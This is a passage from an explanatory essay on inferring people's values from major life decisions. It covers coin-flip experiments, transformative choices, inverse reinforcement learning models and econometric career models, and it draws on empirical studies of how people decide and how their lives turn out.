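| Increase in the share making a change after heads | 11.1 percentage points | 11.2 percentage points |
| Difference in happiness between people who changed and people who didn't | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Estimated effect of the change on happiness (standard error) | 0.55 (0.50) | 2.15 (0.65) |

Happiness was measured on a ten-point scale and averaged about 7. The effect after two months could be due to chance, but the effect after six months was large and statistically significant. For less important decisions, such as whether to go on a diet, the coin had more influence on what people did, but the changes had no clear effect on their happiness.

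People who are truly undecided should do about equally well on average whichever option they take. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. He calls his results "merely suggestive" in the article, but he was more confident in the publisher's announcement, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), which quotes his advice to choose change whenever you can't decide.

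### How far to trust the coin

The coin changed the decision of only about one person in nine, so an estimated effect of 2.15 points among them implies that the heads group as a whole was about 0.24 points happier than the tails group. If the coin affected happiness in some other way, for instance because people liked being told to do something new, the calculation would multiply that effect by nine, so a tenth of a point would add 0.9 to the estimate. For quitting a job, the coin changed the decision of 7% of people, and the estimated effect is 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale.

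The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited most of them through media connected with his *Freakonomics* books, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were having trouble deciding and were willing to let a coin influence the result, so his estimate is weak evidence about a nurse who was sure she wanted to stay. Other people may be less willing to let a coin influence them. In the experiments in *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?*, flipping a coin reduced people's desire for more information, but they kept to their preliminary decision at least as often as people who had not flipped one.

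Levitt relied on what participants told him, and many did not reply. People tossed the coin for important decisions 8,026 times, but the six-month estimates rest on 2,874 responses, partly because the study ended before some surveys were due. To check the answers, he asked about 30% of participants' friends or relatives, whom the participants had named before the toss. On important decisions, these friends reported about the same difference in happiness between people who had changed and people who hadn't as the participants did. He also found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply after heads. But he had too few of the friends' reports to check the estimated effect of the change itself.

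Even an accurate measure of happiness would not settle whether people had chosen badly. Someone may stay in a difficult marriage for the children's sake, knowing that leaving would make her happier. Six months is also too soon to judge some decisions. In the career example, the student would be surveyed at the start of ten years of losses, and a career worth +35 would look like a mistake. Someone who quits a stressful job may feel relief at once and run out of savings later.

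If Levitt is right, though, his finding is a problem for inferring values from choices. Suppose 60% of people thinking of leaving their jobs decide to stay. With σ = 1, the softmax rule implies that staying is worth about 0.4 units more to them than leaving. But if fear of change adds 1 unit to the appeal of staying without making anyone better off, leaving is really worth about 0.6 units more, and the observer would get the direction of their preference wrong.

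Real losses from leaving, such as a lost pension, would affect choices in exactly the same way as fear. An observer can't tell the two apart from choices alone, but how people fare afterwards may help. An observer who relies on later happiness is making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, in this case that happiness is a good guide to what people value.

### When people misjudge their own feelings

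People are not very good at predicting what they will do. Among Levitt's participants who were certain before the coin toss that they would make a change, about 80% of those who got heads had made it two months later, compared with fewer than half of those who got tails. People may find it even harder to predict how they will feel, and research on *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own emotions, has found frequent errors.

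In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference to their happiness for several years. The difference was much smaller among former assistant professors who had already been through the decision. But these were different people, so the gap between forecast and experience may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

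Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) avoided this problem in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* by comparing people's predictions of their life satisfaction in five years with what the same people reported five years later. They used a German survey and looked at people who had recently married, lost a spouse, become unemployed or become disabled. The predictions were systematically wrong, partly because people did not foresee how much they would get used to their new circumstances. Since people made these predictions after the event, the study doesn't show how accurately they would have predicted their satisfaction when deciding whether to marry.

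Psychologists disagree about how large such errors are. Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that some of the apparent error comes from the questions. People asked to predict their feelings after an event tend to predict how they will feel about the event itself, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. They found that people predicted their feelings about the event much more accurately than their feelings in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the error remains in studies that avoid this ambiguity.

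In the career example, an error of this kind could look just like a difference in values. Suppose the patient student refuses because she expects to dislike the work by 2.5 units a year for all thirty years, a total of about 39 after discounting. If the dislike would have faded after five years, the total would be only about 11, and the career would have been worth about +24. An observer who infers a lasting dislike from her refusal would then mistake a wrong forecast for one of her values, unless her values themselves would have changed during those five years.

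Asking her what she expected would help the observer infer what she valued when she refused, because that inference depends on the forecast she actually made, even if it was wrong. But advising her on the next offer requires a better forecast, which may have to come from people who have already done the work.

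## Choices that change the person who makes them

Some decisions change what a person cares about, which didn't happen to the student who overestimated how long she would dislike her work. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes watching friends become parents. Some liked their old friends as much as ever but now preferred spending time with their child. Emigration and religious conversion can change people in similar ways.

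Reward learning normally fits one reward function to everything a person does. Suppose a woman often chooses between going out for the evening and staying home. Going out is worth 1 unit more to her than staying home before she has a child, and 1 unit less afterwards. With σ = 1, she goes out 73% of the time before and 27% of the time after. An observer who fits one reward function to equal numbers of evenings from the two periods will conclude that she is indifferent, even though she had a preference in both.

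The observer can correct this by making parenthood part of the state, so that the reward for going out depends on whether she has a child. The observer can then predict her evenings well, but still can't tell how much she values being a parent. As with the medical student, she would behave the same way if parenthood were more rewarding and the decision to have a child correspondingly less rewarding. The correction also assumes that, when she decided, she counted the rewards of the parent she would become as her own and discounted them only for delay. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can choose this way.

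### Paul's argument

In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes two ways an experience can change a person. It can teach them something they could not have learned otherwise, and it can alter their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, changes a person only in the first way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Paul's point that you can't learn from other people's descriptions what durian tastes like or how much you will value the taste. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it changes a person in both ways, and her main example is having a child.

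Her argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which a chooser needs a value and a probability for each outcome. When people think about having a child, they base much of the value on what their lives would be like. But they can't know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one. They therefore can't assign a reliable value to that outcome, and without one they can't compare it with staying childless.

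A prospective parent's uncertainty differs from the ordinary kind because she doesn't know what each outcome would be worth to her. Someone who bets $100 on an even chance of winning $105 doesn't know whether she'll win, but she knows what each result is worth and can calculate an average gain of $2.50.

Even if she did, having a child might change her preferences, and she would have to decide whether to use her present or later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds that she may not regard the later person as herself at all. It retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he ever loses his ideals. A forecast that he will be a contented landowner gives him no reason to want that future.

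If Paul is right, a person's decision to have a child can't show how much she values being a parent, because she had no reliable estimate of that value when she decided. An IRL algorithm would still estimate it from her decision.

### Learning from people who have already chosen

Many philosophers reject the claim that prospective parents know so little. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that having a child may not be transformative for such a person, because she has already had the experience that matters. An observer would then need to know someone's history to tell whether her decision was transformative.

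Others accept that prospective parents don't know what parenthood is like, but deny that they need to know this to choose rationally. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be rational to look. Similarly, a woman could learn from parents' reports how likely she is to be glad she had a child, even if she can't learn from them what it will be like.

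Parents' experiences vary more than those of people who look into the box, so a prospective parent needs to know which parents she resembles. In an example Sarah Moss gives with invented figures, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't assume her own chance is 50%. With a decision as large as having a child, a prospective parent may not know which of her traits matter. This limits what she can learn from statistics, but she can still learn something from them.

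Paul also thinks people should make such choices authentically, by their own values, and that adopting other people's ratings fails to do this, even with better statistics. Many people seem to share some of this concern. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked participants to imagine choosing between a partner who was a better match on paper and one who felt right. Participants strongly favoured the one who felt right, even though the matching method was accurate in the story. The choices were imaginary, but the results suggest that people do not always want to make their most personal decisions by careful calculation.

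Paul's own solution is to choose for *revelation*, by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. If a woman has a child for this reason, her choice shows that she wanted to find out, but it is little evidence of how much she values family life. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this approach neglects moral reasons and the commitments that already define people. A couple who have a child mainly out of curiosity seem not to be considering the child. A wish for discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two new lives, since either would satisfy it.

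### Drifting and aspiring

Some large changes don't come from a single decision. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, argues that decision theory suits only middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics suits only middle-sized objects. She contrasts *opting*, her term for making a decision that transforms the person, with *drifting*, in which a person's life changes direction through small steps, without a decision to change it. Two people may meet for coffee, then for dinner, and decades later be married and share a life that neither could have imagined. An observer who recorded every dinner would learn that they enjoyed each other's company, but would find no decision that showed how they valued the marriage compared with other lives they could have had.

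Ullmann-Margalit doubts that people can rationally make choices that change who they are, but thinks they can make them reasonably, for example by living together before they marry. This makes the change more gradual and easier to undo. An observer could take such a trial as a sign that the couple has only a weak preference for marriage, when they may just be trying to find out what they want.

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often work towards values they do not yet hold. Thomason explains in a review of the book that people who decide to become parents have usually spent a long time imagining parenthood and watching how others do it. The decision is only one moment in a longer change. Callard calls such a person's reasons *proleptic*, meaning provisional and aimed at something whose value the person only partly grasps.

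Suppose a student goes to a concert every week because she wants to learn to love classical music, though most of the concerts still bore her. An algorithm may treat the concerts like the medical student's exams, as something unpleasant now that brings a later benefit. This is partly right, but the medical student already wants to be a doctor, while the concertgoer doesn't yet value music the way she hopes to.

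*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants seem to have only intellectual respect for what they pursue, and no real desire for it. If real aspirants also enjoy some of what they do, an ordinary reward function can explain part of their behaviour.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew accepts that values change and offers a rule for choosing anyway. He treats a person as a group of selves at different times, each with its own values. To evaluate an option, the chooser takes the value that each self would give to the life that results, multiplies it by a weight for that self, and adds up the results:

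$$U(\text{option})=\alpha_{\text{past}}U_{\text{past}}+\alpha_{\text{present}}U_{\text{present}}+\alpha_{\text{future}}U_{\text{future}}$$

The weights for each option add up to 1. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. Police work would leave her little room to direct herself. Her past and present selves value life as a police officer at 2 and life as a conservation officer at 6. If she joins the police, she expects to become more conformist and to value that life at 18. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same and she will still value that life at 6.

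If her future police self has a weight of w, joining the police is worth

$$2(1-w)+18w=2+16w$$

This is more than 6 only if w is greater than 1/4. With a weight of 0.2, joining the police is worth 5.2, so Aneri should choose conservation. If all three selves count equally, joining the police is worth about 7.3, so she should do that instead.

Pettigrew cites research on police recruits as evidence that the job itself changes people's values, though recruits may also have leaned toward those values before they joined. He rejects giving all of a person's selves equal weight as a general rule, because this would often require people to adopt whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Someone in an oppressive society might do best under that rule by learning to approve of the society. He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the chooser's present ones.

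An observer also doesn't know how much weight Aneri gives her future self. If she joins the police, she may already prefer police work, contrary to the figures above. Or she may expect to value it at 18 and give her future self a weight above 1/4, or expect to value it at 10 and give that self a weight above 1/2. If she refuses, an observer may mistakenly call her impatient when she cares a great deal about the distant future but little about a future self with different values.

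Paul objects that Pettigrew's rule treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. The rule also requires a common scale on which the later Aneri's 18 is nine times as far from zero as the present Aneri's 2, and it is hard to know how to construct one.

Pettigrew shows that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. In one example, adopting a child is worth 2 if the outcome is described as becoming her parent, but 0 if the chooser separates the cases in which the child is introverted and extroverted. Not adopting is worth 1 under both descriptions, so the decision reverses. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the chooser's selves would care about, which an observer working with a short list of features can't do.

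We can't tell whether a decision was right just from knowing that the person is glad she made it. Pettigrew imagines choosing between two novels, each so absorbing that he would be glad to have read whichever one he picked. Similarly, some people in Camilleri's study who rated a decision very good might have rated the opposite decision just as highly, even if they perfectly remembered what they had wanted when they decided.

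### Options that are hard to rank

Even before a choice changes anyone, its options may have no clear order. *How to Make Hard Choices* (Chang, 2015) gives the example of choosing between careers as an artist and an accountant. Chang argues that the two careers may be *on a par* for a given person, meaning that the person can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

If the careers were equally good, a small rise in the accountant's salary would make accountancy the better career. But someone torn between them would probably still be torn after the rise. One explanation is that she can't compare the careers at all. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, rejects this explanation because she thinks what justifies a choice is always some relation between the options.

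The softmax rule cannot represent parity. It gives two equal options a 50% chance each, and if σ is 1, improving one by half a unit raises its chance to 62%. If the options are on a par, the same improvement may make no difference. An observer could tell these cases apart only by seeing the same person make many such choices before and after the improvement.

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, argues that when a person's other reasons don't settle a choice, she can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it. Someone who commits to art makes herself a person for whom art is the right choice. Not all philosophers accept that people can create reasons by an act of will. If Chang is right, the artist's later devotion is not evidence that she preferred art beforehand. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, go further and consider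 whether people have any preferences about such decisions before they make them.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Such doubts lead Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues to question the goal of learning people's preferences (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a *preferential gap* and attribute such gaps to values that have no common scale.

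One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately by each of her values, weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. An observer can then distinguish changes in her values that would look the same in a single reward function. For example, an emigrant who has come to care less about voting may understand political freedom as before but give it less weight, or she may have changed her mind about what freedom requires.

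Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. For a system that helps with many parts of a person's life, they recommend following the standards of a good assistant instead of satisfying her preferences. But people would still have to agree on what a good assistant should do when a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

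Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about the structure of people's values. Language models may help, since they learn from human writing how people use words such as "honest" and "helpful". The researchers offer all this as a research agenda, so we don't yet know how well their approach would work for life decisions.

### Whose values the choice reveals

When a woman emigrates at 30, an observer could take the move as evidence of what she valued then, what she values now, or the kind of person she wanted to become. To judge whether she chose well by her own standards at the time, the observer needs to know her values at 30. To advise her at 45, the observer should rely more on what she has done since, because the move may have changed her. If she moved to become more independent, she may not have valued independence much yet, and the observer will probably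 learn of that aim only from what she said or tried beforehand.

The safest approach is therefore to treat each choice as evidence about the person's values when she made it, and to assume that those values persisted only where there is reason to think so. This makes the shortage of examples worse. In the earlier example of ten values at four levels each, the observer would need 40 bits instead of 20 if a move could have changed all ten values. If the move changed only two, the observer would need about 5.5 extra bits to identify them and at most 4 more to find their new levels.

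Before someone decides, an adviser has to choose whose values to use. A system that learned only from Aneri's past would recommend conservation, and one that learned only from officers who came to love the job would recommend the police. Either system would have to ask her how much weight she gives to the values of the officer she might become.

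## Inferring preferences and predicting paths from thousands of lives

One person makes few big decisions, but a survey can follow thousands of people through the same ones. Since the 1980s, economists have fitted dynamic discrete choice models to data from such surveys, inferring reward functions from many people's choices about school, work and family. Other researchers have since used larger collections of records to predict what people will do, or what will happen to them, without inferring a reward function.

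### One formula with several meanings

In the simplest version of the theory, a person maximises her expected total reward, so she always makes the same choice in the same situation unless two options are exactly equal. But in real data, two nurses with the same pay, savings and distance from their parents may respond differently to the same job offer, and a model that allows only one response gives the other a probability of zero.

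Economists solve this by adding a hidden amount, ε, to the value of each option. The nurse knows these amounts but the observer doesn't, and she picks the option for which Q(s, a) + ε(a) is largest. As Rawat and Rust explain, this produces the softmax rule if the hidden amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. With σ = 1, the probability that every option turns out to be worth less than some number x is

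$$\prod_a \exp\big(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))}\big)=\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is another Gumbel distribution, so the best option's value has the same type of distribution as each option's value. Each option contributes exp(Q(s, a)) to the sum, and its chance of being the best is its share of that sum, which is the softmax rule.

In entropy-based IRL there are no hidden amounts. The chooser picks a probability for each option and receives a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to σ times the entropy of those probabilities:

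$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is zero for someone who always does the same thing and highest for someone who chooses evenly among all the options. Suppose again that staying is worth 1 unit more to the nurse than leaving, and σ is 1. If she always stays, she gets 1 unit and no bonus. If she stays half the time, she gets 0.5 plus a bonus of 0.69, or 1.19. Her total is highest when she stays 73% of the time, the same share the softmax rule gives, and she gets 0.73 plus a bonus of 0.58, or 1.31.

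*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models also match over whole sequences of choices. If the scale of the hidden amounts equals the weight on entropy, and both models use the same reward function and discount factor, then each option's value and each trajectory's probability are the same in both. Researchers therefore cannot use a record of choices, however long, to tell which model is right.

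But the models have different implications for the nurses who leave. On the economists' reading, the average hidden amount attached to a chosen option is −ln π(a | s), which is 0.31 for nurses who stay and 1.31 for nurses who leave. Staying also has a visible advantage of 1 unit, so the average total is 1.31 for both groups, and the nurses who leave do as well on average as those who stay. If the noise consists of mistakes instead, every nurse who leaves is 1 unit worse off than if they had stayed.

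Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. They mention Matějka and McKay's alternative, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, so a nurse might leave because she had not looked closely enough at what she would lose. That model covers only a single choice, and nobody has a simple way to extend it to people who learn about their options over many years. Entropy can also reflect just the observer's caution, not the nurse's tastes, as in the maximum entropy principle.

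Some IRL methods do treat the noise as error, and these can give different answers when one choice leads to another. Under both the hidden-amounts model and the entropy model, having two equally good options next year is worth 0.69 units more than having one. A student therefore has a reason to take a general degree that keeps several careers open. The Bayesian IRL method that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 values each choice as if the person will take the best option later, so a second equal option adds nothing. An observer using that method might conclude that the student enjoys general courses, when she only wanted to postpone her decision.

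### Eleven years of young men's careers

Keane and Wolpin (1997), in *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, fitted a well-known model of this kind to the U.S. survey that later produced the estimate of 12.9 jobs per person. They followed 1,373 white men who were 16 or younger in October 1977, using up to 11 years of data on each, from age 16 to 26 at the latest. The sample has 12,359 yearly observations, or about nine per man, according to ekw-data's *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, an online notebook that reproduces it. Only 262 men remain at age 26, partly because the data end before many of them reached that age.

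Keane and Wolpin assigned each man to one of five activities every year. The table shows the percentage of men in each activity at four ages, and the percentage who were still in it a year later.

| Activity | Age 16 | Age 18 | Age 21 | Age 26 | Still in it a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 85.8 | 41.6 | 21.1 | 5.0 | 64 |
| Home | 10.6 | 21.9 | 19.7 | 12.2 | 47 |
| Blue-collar work | 3.3 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 | 73 |
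| White-collar work | 0.3 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 33.6 | 67 |
| Military | 0.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 80 |

These categories don't always correspond to what a man chose. A year counted as school only if he completed a grade, and as work only if he had a job of at least 20 hours a week in two thirds of the weeks checked. Every other year counted as "home". A man who was enrolled all year and failed, one who spent the year looking for work and one who looked after a sick parent would all count as having chosen to stay at home.

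The model's state records a man's age, his years of schooling, and his years of experience in each of the three kinds of work. Rewards are measured in dollars. In the first version, the reward for working is the wage, which depends on skill, and skill grows with schooling and experience. The estimates imply that a year of schooling raises white-collar pay by almost 10% and blue-collar pay by about 2%. The reward for school is the value a man gets from attending, minus tuition if he is in college, and the reward for home is the value of being there.

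Each option also has a hidden amount that changes every year. Keane and Wolpin used normal distributions for these amounts instead of Gumbel distributions, and let the amounts be correlated across options, so that a good year for one kind of work could tend to be a bad year for another. This is more realistic, but the softmax formula does not hold exactly, so a computer has to approximate the choice probabilities numerically.

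Some differences between people last much longer than a year. To allow for these, the model assumes that there are four *types* of men, who differ at 16 in their skills and in how much they value school and home. Each man knows his own type, but the researchers don't. They therefore calculate how likely his history would be for each type and take a weighted average:

$$P(\text{history})=\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\prod_{t} P(c_t\mid s_t,k)$$

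Here c_t is what he did and earned at age t, s_t is his recorded situation, and p_k is the share of type k among men with the same schooling at 16. The product runs over the ages at which the survey observed him.

To estimate the model, a computer starts with a guess at the unknown numbers. It works out the best choice in every situation at age 65, then at 64, and so on back to 16, since each year's choice depends on the value of what follows. It then calculates the probability of all the men's histories under that guess, adjusts the numbers to raise that probability, and repeats the process until it can't raise the probability further.

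### How well the model fitted

The first version of the model had 50 unknown numbers and fit the data badly. Above all, it underestimated how often men kept doing the same thing from one year to the next. For example, 47.2% of the men at home in one year were still at home the next, but the model predicted 24.0%. For men in the military, the actual figure was 80.5% and the prediction was 47.6%.

Keane and Wolpin then added 33 more numbers to account for the cost of finding a job in a new occupation, the cost of going back to school, the pleasures and drawbacks of work apart from pay, and the satisfaction of having a diploma. They judged that the extended model did "an excellent job" of fitting the data.

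The extended model estimates dollar values for several things that have no market price. *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Heckman, 2021), a set of lecture slides on the article, gives the main estimates. Apart from pay, a year of white-collar work is worth $2,543 less than a year of military service, which includes room and board, and a year of blue-collar work is worth $3,157 less. A college diploma adds $2,005 to the value of every later year, whatever the man does. The estimated discount factor is 0.936, though this depends on the rest of the model being right.

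Some of these figures are hard to read as values. Going back to high school after leaving has an estimated cost of $23,283, but no one paid that amount. The estimate is large because so few men went back. Some may have felt embarrassed, and others may have had children to support, forgotten the material, or never thought of returning. These men would want different things from an adviser, but the model uses the same number to account for all their choices.

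Keane and Wolpin also compared their forecasts with those of a simpler model, which skips the backward calculation and approximates the value of each option with a formula. Later surveys recorded what men of the same generation were doing up to age 33. The full model's forecasts for white-collar work were very close to the survey figures, while the simpler model's were too high. The simpler model was more accurate for blue-collar work. Heckman concludes that the two would be hard to choose between on forecasting alone, so the forecasts give little reason to believe the full model's rewards are the true ones.

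Rawat and Rust describe a more demanding test. Todd and Wolpin (2006) used data from a field experiment on a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. They fitted a structural model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children to the control group, then used it to predict how the treatment group would behave. The predictions were accurate. This is better evidence that the inferred rewards capture something real, because none of the families used to fit the model had received the payments.

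### What was settled at sixteen

The four types differ greatly in the total reward they can expect from age 16 onwards. The table gives the extended model's estimate of the average for each type, in discounted dollars.

| Type | Share of men | Expected lifetime utility at 16 | Main differences from other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | $413,911 | Best white-collar skills; values school and home most |
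| 2 | 23% | $391,162 | Best blue-collar skills |
| 3 | 39% | $225,026 | Weakest civilian skills; values school and home least |
| 4 | 21% | $286,311 | Values school second most; third in civilian skills |

According to Heckman's slides, differences between types account for 90% of the variance in lifetime utility in the model's simulated lives. The types combine abilities with tastes, so the figure does not show that values are fixed by age 16. A man's skills at that age also reflect his upbringing and earlier schooling, which a different policy might have changed. The figure therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one sometimes drawn from it, that most of a person's future is decided by 16.

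The model's assumptions also contribute to the high figure. The model draws new hidden amounts every year, unrelated to the previous year's, so good and bad luck largely cancel out over a working life. If a man's health failed permanently at 19, the model could explain his history only by treating him as a less fortunate type from the beginning, or as someone who had bad luck every year.

Heckman asks whether these types are a black box. Keane and Wolpin made them somewhat less opaque by comparing them with family background. About 40% of the sons of college-educated mothers were probably type 1, compared with about 4% of the sons of mothers who had not finished high school. But average expected lifetime utility differed by only about $53,000 between these two groups of sons, while the gap between types 1 and 3 was almost $189,000. Knowing a man's background therefore still leaves much uncertainty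 about his type.

A man's own choices and wages can reduce that uncertainty, and pooling makes this much easier. Identifying which of four types he belongs to takes at most 2 bits of information, while the observer in the earlier example needed 20 bits to find one person's weights on ten values. Nine years of choices and wages may well provide 2 bits, even though the choices are closely related. But the observer has to assume that everyone belongs to one of the four types and that all the other numbers in the model are the same for everyone.

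Researchers can use the model's estimated rewards to calculate who would gain from a policy. A forecast of behavior, such as college attendance, can't show this on its own. Keane and Wolpin simulated a college subsidy of $2,000 a year. Type 1 men gained $5,717 on average over their lives, and the other types gained between $1,210 and $1,798. The subsidy cost $2,204 per man, so if everyone shared the cost equally, only type 1 men would gain more than they paid.

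### Adding marriage and children

Careers and families affect each other, so a model that includes only careers can attribute a choice to the wrong value. A woman who turns down a promotion may care little about money, or she may be planning to have a child. *Career and Family Decisions* (Eckstein, Keane and Lifshitz, 2019) models education, employment, marriage, divorce and fertility together to explain why American women born in 1975 led such different lives from those born in 1935. Between these generations, married women's wages grew twice as fast as married men's, and married women became much more likely to have a job.

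An earlier version, *Sources of Change in the Life-Cycle Decisions of American Men and Women* (Eckstein, Keane and Lifshitz, 2016), explains that in the model single people decide for themselves, married people decide jointly, and men and women meet in a marriage market. A marriage therefore depends on both people's preferences and on whom each happened to meet. When a couple decides that one of them will stop working, an observer can infer what either of them values only by assuming something about how they weigh each other's interests.

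Eckstein and colleagues assume that preferences stayed the same from one generation to the next, while people's circumstances changed. BEROC's *Career and Family Decisions* (2018), a summary of a talk on the paper, lists these circumstances as parents' education, marriage opportunities, the cost of divorce, wages and control over fertility. The model fits the changes in wages, employment, education, marriage and divorce very well.

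This shows that changing circumstances could explain the differences between the generations. It doesn't show that women's values stayed the same, because the researchers assumed that from the start. A model in which later generations cared more about their careers, and circumstances changed less, might fit equally well. The difference matters for learning values from these data. If mainly circumstances changed, many women born in 1935 would have liked the lives of women born in 1975 but never had the chance, whereas if mainly values changed, they mostly wanted the lives they had.

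The data also limit what the model can show about any one woman. Eckstein and colleagues used a large government survey that asks about income and employment every year but does not follow the same people through their lives. They compared the model with averages for each generation, split by marital status. These averages can show how strongly women in general respond to higher wages, but not which women cared most about their work.

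### Values these models leave out

Models of this kind can represent any value that the researcher includes as a feature and that affects a recorded choice. Together, these two models cover income, time at home, education, marriage and children. Keane and Wolpin also include the pleasure of being at school and the satisfaction of having a diploma. Many people care about these things, but the list omits much of what makes a life decision hard.

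The nurse's refusal would not appear in Keane and Wolpin's model. Nursing counts as white-collar work in both her home town and the distant city, so the model would record the same choice whether she stayed or left. A researcher could add location as an option and distance from parents as a feature, but would have to think of this in advance, and every added feature requires more data.

The extended model also leaves out differences in taste for particular kinds of work. The non-wage drawbacks of white-collar work are the same for all four types, so men differ in how good they are at a job but not in how much they like it. The model infers skill largely from wages, so a gifted man who teaches for low pay because he loves teaching would appear to have weak white-collar skills, and the model would miss the value that shaped his career.

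Moral and political commitments are harder still to include. A man who refuses to join the army because he is a pacifist and one who refuses because he has a better offer are both recorded in another category. Each man's type is also fixed at age 16, so a conversion at 25 that changed what he cared about would appear as a run of unusual hidden amounts. Researchers could let types change, but would then need to distinguish a lasting change in values from a few years of bad luck, using only a few choices per person.

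The model also assumes that each man knows how wages depend on schooling and experience, but Wiswall and Zafar's findings make this doubtful. If men who left school early underestimated the returns to education, the model would overestimate their dislike of school.

### Predicting lives without a reward function

Researchers who only want to predict what people will do don't need a reward function or the assumptions behind it. Economists call models that summarise behaviour without one *reduced-form*, and Rawat and Rust compare them to imitation learning, the copying of demonstrations discussed earlier. Even a crude method does fairly well in Keane and Wolpin's sample. The transition rates suggest that always predicting "the same as last year" would be right about 65% of the time, without any information about what the men valued.

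The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much such predictions could improve with far richer data. Salganik and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. The data came from a study of more than 4,000 families with children born in large American cities around 2000, and contained almost 13,000 variables recorded between the child's birth and age 9. The 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

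The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple regression with four variables that a social scientist had chosen.

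A follow-up by Lundberg and colleagues (2024), *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, drew on interviews with 40 of the families. Some important events happened after the teams' last data were collected, and others involved things the survey didn't cover. Better algorithms can't remove the errors these events cause. But there were also too few families to learn every pattern the variables might contain, so a larger sample might have allowed better predictions.

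These results are limited evidence about life decisions, because only one of the six outcomes, whether the child's main carer took part in job training, was close to a choice between options. Eviction and losing a job are mostly things that happen to people, so a researcher could know exactly what a family values and still predict eviction poorly. Grades depend on ability and teaching as well as on effort.

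Denmark's national registers offer a much larger sample, covering about six million people. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2024), Savcisens and colleagues describe life2vec, a model built like a language model but trained on sequences of events such as jobs, changes in income and medical diagnoses. In one test, the model predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from the start of 2016. It was right about 78% of the time in a group where half had died. Far fewer than half of people that age die within four years, so this figure doesn't show how reliable a prediction of death would be for an ordinary Dane.

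The researchers also used life2vec to predict people's answers to extraversion questions in a personality survey, and it did better than the methods they compared it with. This task is closer to what an observer of values needs, since it links a record of events to something people said about themselves. But extraversion is a trait rather than a value, and two equally outgoing people may disagree about whether to move away from their parents.

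The PreFer data challenge concerns having a child, which many people do decide deliberately. Sivak and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge to Predict Fertility*. Teams had to predict which people in the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have a child in the following three years. One dataset came from a survey that asks people about their attitudes and plans, and the other from registers of the whole population. Comparing the two can show whether asking a smaller group what they want improves predictions more than having basic records on everyone. Even so, whether someone has a child does not always reflect a decision, since some people who want a child can't have one and others have one without planning to.

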